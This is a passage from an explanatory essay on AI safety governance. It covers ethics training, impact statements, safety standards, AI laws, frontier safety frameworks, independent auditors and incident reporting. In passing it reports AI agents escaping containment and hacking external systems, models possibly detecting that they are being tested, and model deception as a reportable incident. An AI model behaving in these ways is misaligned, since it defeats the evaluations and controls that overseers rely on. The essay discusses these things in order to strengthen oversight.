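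Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who didn't.

With groups this small, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The control group had also heard about ethical standards, which may have reduced the difference. Participants did not have to do a hazard analysis or argue with a real manager. Still, the result is discouraging, because people who have just read a code are probably more likely to follow it than people who read it years ago.

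Familiarity with the scandal may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case chose to write the software, while some of the others did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting decisions with well-known consequences might influence developers. The students who mentioned the case may have differed from the others in other ways, but a lecturer could test the idea by teaching only some classes about accidents such as the Therac-25 overdoses.

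### What courses have changed

Many universities now add short ethics sessions to ordinary computing courses, so that students meet the subject several times without taking a separate course. Harvard began one such programme, and its evaluation in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) found that over 80% of students in every course agreed that the sessions were interesting. This is useful for planning courses, but it doesn't show that students will build anything differently.

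Northeastern University also measured attitudes. Its sessions come fairly close to hazard analysis. In an AI course, for example, students choose an application and list the people it affects, the conflicts between their interests, and the worst that could happen if it were widely used. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of students before and after one or two such sessions, with 189 usable pairs of answers. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

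| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need help from experts in several disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before university, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

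The last statement was a check, because a lecture can't change what students wanted before they arrived. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as much as agreement that designers should consider moral implications. Only the first and third statements changed significantly more than the check did. Most students already agreed strongly with the second and fourth before the sessions, which left little room for improvement.

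Students also said afterwards that the sessions had motivated them to deal with ethical concerns at work. Kopec and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to follow students into their jobs to find out whether these attitudes survive commercial pressure. The practitioners in the interview study already cared about harm but lacked time and authority. A course can't provide either, though it could give future managers a reason to provide both to their staff.

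### Asking authors to disclose harm

Researchers can also make disclosure a condition of publication. In March 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues, in *It's Time to Do Something*, complained that computing researchers routinely described the benefits of their work and left out the harm. They wanted peer reviewers to require authors to discuss both. A reviewer could recommend rejecting a paper for failing to disclose a likely harm, but dangerous research could still be published if the paper disclosed the harm properly.

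NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, tried a weaker version in 2020. It required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences, but reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of that statement. Researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. Separately, the organisers sent a few papers to ethics reviewers and rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

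Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 of these statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were. "This could be misused" and "an insurer could use this to identify people with a genetic disease" both describe negative impacts, but only the second identifies a specific harm to prevent. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues analysed the statements from the whole conference in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what they wrote.

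Neither study could show whether the requirement changed any research. Authors wrote the statements after finishing their experiments, with a deadline close, so writing one could easily change only how they presented or released the work.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that also covered matters such as reproducibility. In the 2025 version, authors have to say whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. They can answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explain why, but the conference rejects papers that leave the checklist out. The guidance asks them to consider three kinds of harm:

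- harm when people use the technology as intended and it works correctly
- harm when people use it as intended and it gives wrong results
- harm from misuse, deliberate or accidental

These correspond closely to the hazards ISO 21448 covers in cars, to ordinary failures, and to foreseeable misuse and attack. Another question covers safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse.

The International Conference on Machine Learning has required an impact statement since 2024, but it offers authors a standard sentence to use where they think it fits. It states that there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This saves time when a paper only proves a theorem about averages, for example, but it also lets authors meet the requirement without considering the consequences of their work.

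Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a more detailed form in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). It draws on safety engineering and concerns existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Researchers would add a sheet to their paper explaining how the work could reduce such a risk, how much the result depends on fragile assumptions, and whether it also makes AI systems more capable in general. The last question is a good one because a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful for an attack. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in examples themselves, but the sheet is voluntary, so nobody can refuse a paper for lacking one.

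### Whether authors can foresee the uses

Researchers often object that they can't know what others will do with their work, and they are often right. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and reported tests mainly on translation. The researchers could not have predicted that a hospital receptionist would ask a program based on their design about chest pain.

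The usual reply is that authors have a duty to look for harm, not to predict it correctly. Engineers already work to a similar standard. Someone should have compared the unprotected number with Ariane 5's planned trajectory, even though the team didn't have to foresee an explosion. Similarly, a reviewer can check whether a skin cancer detector was tested on dark skin, but can't tell whether an author has named every future misuse.

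The reply works well for research that is close to a use and much less well for general methods. NeurIPS accepts this, since it doesn't expect the inventors of a generic training method to point out that it could speed up making fake videos. But general methods may also have the largest effects, so a form attached to a paper will miss some of the most important cases, and the people who later apply the method have to analyse those.

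Researchers who are required to look for hazards may also just write a paragraph saying they did. Reviewers could reduce this risk by asking what the researchers examined and what they changed as a result. A statement like "We removed 300 patient names from the data before release" is much easier to check than "We considered misuse."

### Grants that wait for a review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review asks its questions before the research starts. Universities already review experiments on people, but those reviews mainly protect the participants and don't cover effects on the rest of society. Michael Bernstein and colleagues describe how Stanford filled this gap in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021):

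1. A funding programme chooses proposals on their merits.
2. The researchers write a statement of the risks to society and what they will do about each one.
3. A panel from several disciplines reads it and may ask for changes.
4. The university releases the money when the researchers have completed the review.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to the university's AI institute, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It sent 10 of the 35 smaller proposals (29%) back for more work. The concerns it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible military or criminal uses, and data that left some groups out.

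Bernstein and colleagues report answers from 26 researchers. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Even if those 26 were a random sample, their unanimous answer couldn't rule out that about 11% of researchers would refuse. They were also answering the people who ran the review, and some may have rated it generously because they would go through it again.

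The 58% is still more encouraging than anything measured at NeurIPS, because it concerns changes to the research and not only to the paper. A researcher who learns in advance that her data leave out older patients can collect data on them. But the figure relies on researchers' own accounts of the effect, and there was no comparison group to show what they would have done without the panel. We also can't tell from the study whether the changes prevented any harm, or whether the researchers kept their promises once they had the money.

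### Work that never leaves a company

These mechanisms constrain little of the work done inside companies. American licensing laws mostly exempt company employees, and an AI developer doesn't need a university grant. Company researchers do submit papers to conferences, but the company decides which ones. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data. OpenAI published the report without submitting it to a conference, so no reviewer could ask for those details.

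Customers could apply some of the same pressure without waiting for a law. The hospital could refuse to buy an appointment agent unless a named engineer at the supplier had signed its hazard analysis. The engineer could sign for the code that stops late moves and for the tests of how the model reads letters, but she could not guarantee that the model will always read them correctly. A supplier might refuse a single hospital, but a national health service would have a better chance of getting the signature.

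Companies could also copy Stanford's arrangement, using computing time in place of the grant. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 similarly make a training run wait for a written case and a dissenting report. But the leaders who approve the run are also responsible for the company's next product, whereas Stanford's panel had nothing to gain from a particular project going ahead.

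## Standards, laws and outside examination before release

An aircraft maker can't put a new airliner into service until a regulator certifies it, even if the maker's own engineers believe it is safe. Engineers follow a standard that specifies what analysis to do and requires the most work on the parts that could kill people. Railways, chemical plants and many medical devices work in roughly the same way. The new AI laws copy some of this arrangement, but they seldom give anyone the power to withhold a certificate.

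### How a standard sets the amount of work

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, starts from how often a protective function may fail. Suppose the level gauge on a fuel tank sticks about once in ten years, and the tank then overflows unless a separate shut-off system closes the valve. If the owner can accept an overflow once in 5,000 years, the shut-off system may fail on at most

(1 / 5,000) ÷ (1 / 10) = 1 / 500

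of the occasions when it is needed. The standard defines four safety integrity levels. At level 1 the function may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times as strict. One failure in 500 demands falls within level 2.

Engineers can often check such a figure against maintenance records for hardware, but usually not for software. The standard's tables therefore recommend methods for specifying, designing, testing and later changing software at each level. A colleague from outside the project may be enough to check the work at level 1, while level 4 calls for a separate organisation.

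Aviation classifies software into levels by the worst effect its failure could have. DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept, sets the objectives that software at each level must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision, one at a time |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
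| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives, but at Level A someone other than the author has to check more of the work. The aviation authority then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

All of this depends on rating the hazard correctly, because a function rated too low gets too little work. It also depends on the authority examining the system itself. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

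### Whether the standards prevent accidents

It is hard to show that these standards save lives. The rate of fatal airliner accidents has fallen by well over 90% since the early 1960s, while the rules became stricter. But engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and there was no fleet of uncertified airliners for comparison.

*Out of Control*, first published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1995, examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It traced 44% mainly to the specification, about 21% to changes after the system had entered service, and only 15% to design and implementation. A standard that requires people to write down what a system must do, and to review every later change, is therefore aimed at the right problems, although these figures don't show how many accidents it prevents.

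The fine distinctions between levels have less support. In 2003 Andrew German reported on a re-examination of military aircraft software for Britain's Ministry of Defence. The analysts found some safety-related errors in software that had been through the aviation process, and saw no significant difference between Levels A and B. This isn't very surprising, since the two levels require nearly the same work. The general approach is probably worth having, but the number of objectives doesn't measure safety.

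### Standards written for AI

The older standards fit AI badly. For every safety integrity level except the lowest, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults.

The car industry has gone furthest in filling the gap. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the standards for vehicle faults and for cars that work as designed but not well enough. An engineer using it starts with a safety requirement for the whole car and works out what the AI must do to meet it. The engineer then has to justify the training data, analyse how the AI could fall short, build an assurance argument and keep monitoring the system on the road. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years and must eventually replace or withdraw. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

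Europe needs a broader risk management standard for its AI Act, partly because existing international standards on AI risk mostly help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to other people. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are still preparing one, numbered prEN 18228 in draft. The European Commission asked for the AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have complied with the law.

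Developers already cite some of those existing standards. OpenAI says its governance framework draws on ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. An ISO 42001 certificate shows that a company has a management process but, unlike an aviation certificate, it doesn't address whether a particular model is safe for a particular use.

### What the laws require

The laws differ most in whether a company has to do a specified kind of analysis or can choose its own.

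| Law | What the system is for | How it can fail | After a failure | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | State the purpose and foreseeable misuse | Identify, estimate and reduce the risks | Let a person halt the system in a safe state | National authorities, and for some products an outside certifier |
| EU Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Describe the expected uses | Analyse four named risks and look for others | Prepare for serious incidents | The European Commission, using powers in the Act |
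| California's SB 53 | Publish the intended uses | Publish and follow the company's own method | Publish how the company will respond | No official |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | No official |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much as in California | The same, plus an outside audit | Much as in California | No official |
| California's SB 813 | No duty | No duty, but a way to approve outside assessors | No duty | No official |

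Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to ordinary hazard analysis. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must repeat this throughout the system's life. Another article requires a stop button or something similar that halts the system in a safe state. The drafters seem to have assumed that such a state exists, but a system that people depend on often has no safe state to stop in.

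These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. For most uses on the list, providers will check their own compliance.

Article 9 probably doesn't apply to the hospital's agent. The list of high-risk systems includes those that sort emergency patients by urgency, and some medical software also counts as high-risk, but an agent that follows the doctor's priority fits neither category. It can therefore cause a late cancer diagnosis without anyone having a duty under Article 9 to analyse how that could happen. Article 9 might apply if the supplier advertised that the agent could spot urgent patients.

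The EU Code of Practice covers the model that an AI system is built on. A company can sign it as a way to meet its duties under the AI Act, or show compliance another way. Signatories must build scenarios of how harm could occur, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time they release the model. They must also use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can order a company to restrict or withdraw one.

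The Code lists the same four risks as OpenAI's framework, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the framework's threshold of more than 50 deaths matches California's definition of a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's list therefore seems to come at least as much from regulators as from the company's own search for hazards, although the Code also calls for companies to look for other risks.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 instead relies on companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. The paper defends this as a way to learn about the risks before setting fixed rules that might turn out badly. A large developer must assess catastrophic risks but can choose its own method. California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to do what it said it would.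 This gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, since a company that promises 12 specific tests and runs 11 is easier to fine than one that promises "appropriate" testing.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

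Mowshowitz's *AI #170* describes the Illinois law as a variation on the other two with outside audits added. The audits are an improvement, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that they check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company can pass by following a weak one. The auditors of the Nimrod's safety case similarly checked whether the people who prepared it had followed the process.

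California's SB 813 sets up a way to recognise independent organisations that can assess AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor signed both in September 2026 and told state agencies to act quickly, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither law requires a frontier developer to pass an assessment before release.

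### Who can stop a release

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. They object that the government is using laws written for other purposes, and want Congress to create an expert agency that can require safety testing.

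Government officials approved access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim calls this a licensing regime in practice, without defined standards for what makes a model safe to release, though he was glad that the government had acted. An aircraft maker knows before it starts what evidence the regulator will want. An AI developer that has to guess can't plan its hazard analysis to produce that evidence, so it may reasonably spend the money on lobbying instead.

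The White House then talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for assessing cyber risks, and asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. It didn't plan to publish the details. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe, and compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s. But Congress put aircraft inspection and pilot licences under federal control in 1926, before the science of flight was mature, and the inspectors learnt on the job.

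Several proposals would give someone a clearer power to refuse:

- A House draft from June 2026, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would license auditors and have them judge whether a developer's measures are adequate, as well as whether it follows them. Transformer found nothing in the draft to make a company obey, but an aide said the final bill would.
- Senators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could also ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports.
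- California's expert panel recommended in November that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development and order emergency shutdowns.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed on 30 November that developers assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and that the government be able to block a model that fails independent tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also quotes critics who consider this too weak and want a ban on AI too powerful to control.

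Both congressional drafts would override at least some state laws. The House draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, so they could not tighten their rules if the federal ones turned out to be weak. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that California's recommendations need new legislation, and the legislature was not due back until 7 December.

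The most useful part of Amodei's proposal is its timing. A check before release comes after the company has spent the money, when refusing to approve the system is expensive for everyone. It also comes too late for hazards that arise during training or internal use, including attacks by models that no customer has used.

### What developers have agreed to

Before these laws, developers mostly wrote their own rules. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they shared several components. The policies define capabilities that would pose a severe risk, and set out how the company will protect a model's weights and restrict its use once the model reaches those capabilities.

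Capability levels resemble integrity levels, since more dangerous models get stronger safeguards. But IEC 61508 sets the same four levels for every company, while each AI developer writes its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built on capability levels. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not manipulation, the fourth risk on OpenAI's list. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

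OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI itself sets that level and decides whether the model meets it. The company takes some sensible precautions. It treats test results as the minimum a model can do, because better tools may bring out more, and it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. A board committee oversees these decisions, but none of these measures requires OpenAI to convince anyone outside the company.

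The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". A company can ignore an auditor's finding it dislikes, though its reputation would suffer somewhat.

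Evaluators who work inside a company might see problems earlier. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow assignments, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

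OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It has a point about standards, but the nuclear industry offers a model. American rules require nuclear power stations to give the regulator's resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. An employee with a concern can approach an inspector directly. At OpenAI, the people most likely to know that a safeguard doesn't work would have to accept that the company will know they spoke to an assessor.

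### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would replace the companies' separate scales with a federal one. It names no author and no bill number, so it has no legal force and gives no clue to who would sponsor it. It has three parts:

- The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish the levels within six months.
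- Federal examiners would work inside the companies that make the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models.
- Suppliers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to document risks, submit to independent tests and disclose known problems. Those that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability.

The scale copies the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A shared scale would be an improvement, because outsiders could compare companies and a company couldn't quietly move its own threshold. But officials can categorise a nuclear facility largely by calculating how much of each radioactive material it holds, and an AI model has no equivalent quantity. The agencies would have to rely on tests of what the model can do, and the results may change if someone gives it new tools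 or if it detects that it is being tested.

The proposal also leaves out an important part of its nuclear example, the detailed hazard analysis. The operator of a Department of Energy nuclear facility starts from the facility's category, then writes this analysis, which the department has to approve. The AI proposal includes a documented risk assessment only for military and intelligence work. For other models, a developer could install the safeguards for its level without working out how those safeguards might fail together.

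The examiners could find such gaps, since they would check the safeguards while the company builds the model. But the proposal doesn't explicitly let them block a release. It also limits them to national security, so they would have no reason to check whether a general-purpose model misreads referral letters.

### Who writes the rules and who pays

People who want more regulation disagree about whom to trust with it. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and others signed a letter asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government, not by AI companies (ARI, 2026). Brundage and colleagues (2026) support the case for audits by pointing out that outsiders can't reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Miles Brundage works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, but the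 observation is fair, and it applies to the hospital, which can't check such claims about the model its agent runs on.

An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract may still be too gentle. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's panel recommended that the state license auditors, take licences away from those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. Having the state assign auditors seems the best of these ideas, because an auditor wouldn't lose work for displeasing a developer.

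Government reviewers can also become too close to an industry. Hatheway (2026) criticised an early plan for federal reviews in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* because the companies would help design the reviews and a bad result might have no consequence. She adds that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, so a regulator may have to hire from the companies it examines or depend on their help. Nuclear regulators limit how long an inspector can stay at one site, partly to prevent inspectors from becoming too close to the people they inspect. An AI regulator could do the same if it had enough qualified people to rotate.

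Another plan would give the work to a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and gets its money from them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body, and that its success would depend on how they designed it. It could pay salaries that attract experts. It would also give the companies a large say in the rules, so someone outside the industry would need the power to overrule it.

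Critics also doubt that anyone knows enough to write good rules. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new regulation and prefers to apply existing laws to each industry's use of AI. He thinks evaluating a model before a developer uses it to build the next one is sensible in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had passed.

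No one can grant or refuse a certificate until Lorica's question is answered, but the question is less of a problem for hazard analysis. Even without a reliable test for loss of control, a regulator could now require a company to list what could go wrong, name the person who can switch the model off, and show that the switch works. It could add pass marks later. Existing sector laws would help with the hospital's agent, but no sector regulator is responsible for a fault that affects a hospital, a bank and a school through the same model.

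When rules require documents, companies tend to focus on producing them. Late in 2025, METR (2025) released an example safety framework, based mainly on the EU Code, for any company to copy and fill in. METR warned that it didn't believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels. A template saves a new company weeks of work and makes it less likely to forget a heading, but it also lets the company produce something that looks like compliance before anyone has thought about its model. To guard against this, an examiner has to understand the system well enough to ask questions that the form doesn't contain.

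Compliance takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. A $1 million outside audit, for example, would take 2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) calls in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules only for the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. SB 53 already places most of its duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

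Large companies have their own reasons to want common rules. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as an argument for shared standards. A careful company loses ground if its rivals carry on, but rules that large companies can easily afford may also keep new rivals out. Fist, Khan and colleagues try to allow for both dangers in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want policies that don't put cautious laboratories at a disadvantage and don't create a regulator that somebody could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

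Exempting small companies from rules about training the largest models is reasonable, since they can't afford to train one, but it makes less sense for products. Aviation doesn't set software levels by the size of the supplier. A five-person firm that writes Level A software has to meet all 71 objectives, while the same firm may have to do almost nothing for a program that controls the cabin lights. The hospital's supplier may well be a small company too, and an appointment that comes nine weeks late is just as bad for the patient whatever the supplier's size.

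## Reporting and investigating failures

Suppose the hospital's agent moves an urgent patient to a slot nine weeks away, and a clerk notices in time. The hospital then forbids such moves, which makes its own patients safer, but every other hospital that bought the same agent still has the fault. For those hospitals to benefit, the first hospital has to report what happened, and someone who doesn't have to decide whom to punish has to find the cause. The findings then have to reach the people who run similar systems, and those people have to respond. Aviation and nuclear power have institutions for these steps, while computing has mostly relied on the company involved.

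### Accident boards

The NTSB, which investigated Uber's crash in Tempe, can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the department's regulators. The manufacturer and the airline lend engineers to the investigation because they know the aircraft best. Their lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the board alone decides the probable cause.

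American law bars people from using the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but they still take some risk because claimants can use much of the factual evidence. The board publishes its findings with recommendations. The Department of Transportation must answer any recommendation addressed to it in writing within 90 days, and must give reasons if it refuses.

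Safety recommendations can be refused or delayed for decades. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that the airline pilots had no system to show them nearby aircraft, although the NTSB had been recommending one for decades. Members of Congress announced an agreement to require it in civilian aircraft only in November 2026.

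### Confidential reports

Many accidents follow a near miss with the same cause. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

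The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has run the scheme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, warns whoever can fix an urgent problem, and puts reports in a public database.

A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots don't qualify if the FAA has caught them in another violation in the past five years. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report mistakes without encouraging them to break the rules.

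An AI version of the aviation reporting scheme would need a different incentive. The aviation scheme waives a penalty for people who report, but AI researchers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear their employer than the government, so the scheme would have to protect their jobs. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

### The nuclear institute

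The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own members.

About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team that includes staff from other power stations to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team watches people work and checks maintenance and training, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps its reports private so that staff will speak openly, but it announces the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

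Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the owner's two most senior executives left within months. Pressure from peers seems to have worked much better once a regulator had closed the plant.

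Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period. Both organizations missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

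### Attempts in computing

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed independent oversight of important algorithms. Reviewers would examine plans before anyone built the system, auditors would monitor it in use, and investigators would analyse major failures. He later called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. Nobody created one, but in 2022 the US government set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Its members came from government and technology companies, and it had no power to compel evidence.

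The board published three reports:

- The first, in July 2022, concerned a flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software that a huge number of other programs use to keep records.
- The second, in August 2023, concerned Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into well-defended companies.
- The third, in April 2024, concerned an intrusion at Microsoft in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials.

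The Microsoft report shows why outside investigators are useful. The company had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial digital key. It later concluded that it had no evidence for this explanation, but did not correct its statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and Microsoft accepted responsibility for the problems the report described.

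In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. The board was still investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. President Biden had created it by executive order, so the new administration could end it without a vote in Congress.

### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. Editors check each submission, usually a news article, and either create a new entry or add it to an existing one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds cases by searching news coverage automatically.

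AI incident databases record only failures that someone noticed, blamed on AI and found interesting enough to publish. They are more likely to include a chatbot that insults a celebrity than a hospital appointment that comes nine weeks late. They also don't count the tasks that went well, so the number of entries isn't a failure rate, and a rise in entries may only mean that people are using AI more.

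It also isn't always clear what one entry represents. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is a single entry with an AI-written summary, but it covers breaches by agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A team filling in a failure worksheet can look through the databases for failures it hadn't considered. The databases are less useful for finding causes, because they usually lack sensitive evidence such as the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted.

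### What the EU and California require

Mandatory reporting should reveal failures that never reach the news. The EU and California both require developers of the most advanced models to report failures. In the EU, the AI Act imposes this duty, and the Code of Practice adds details for companies that sign it.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some kinds of deception by a model |
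| Deadline | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
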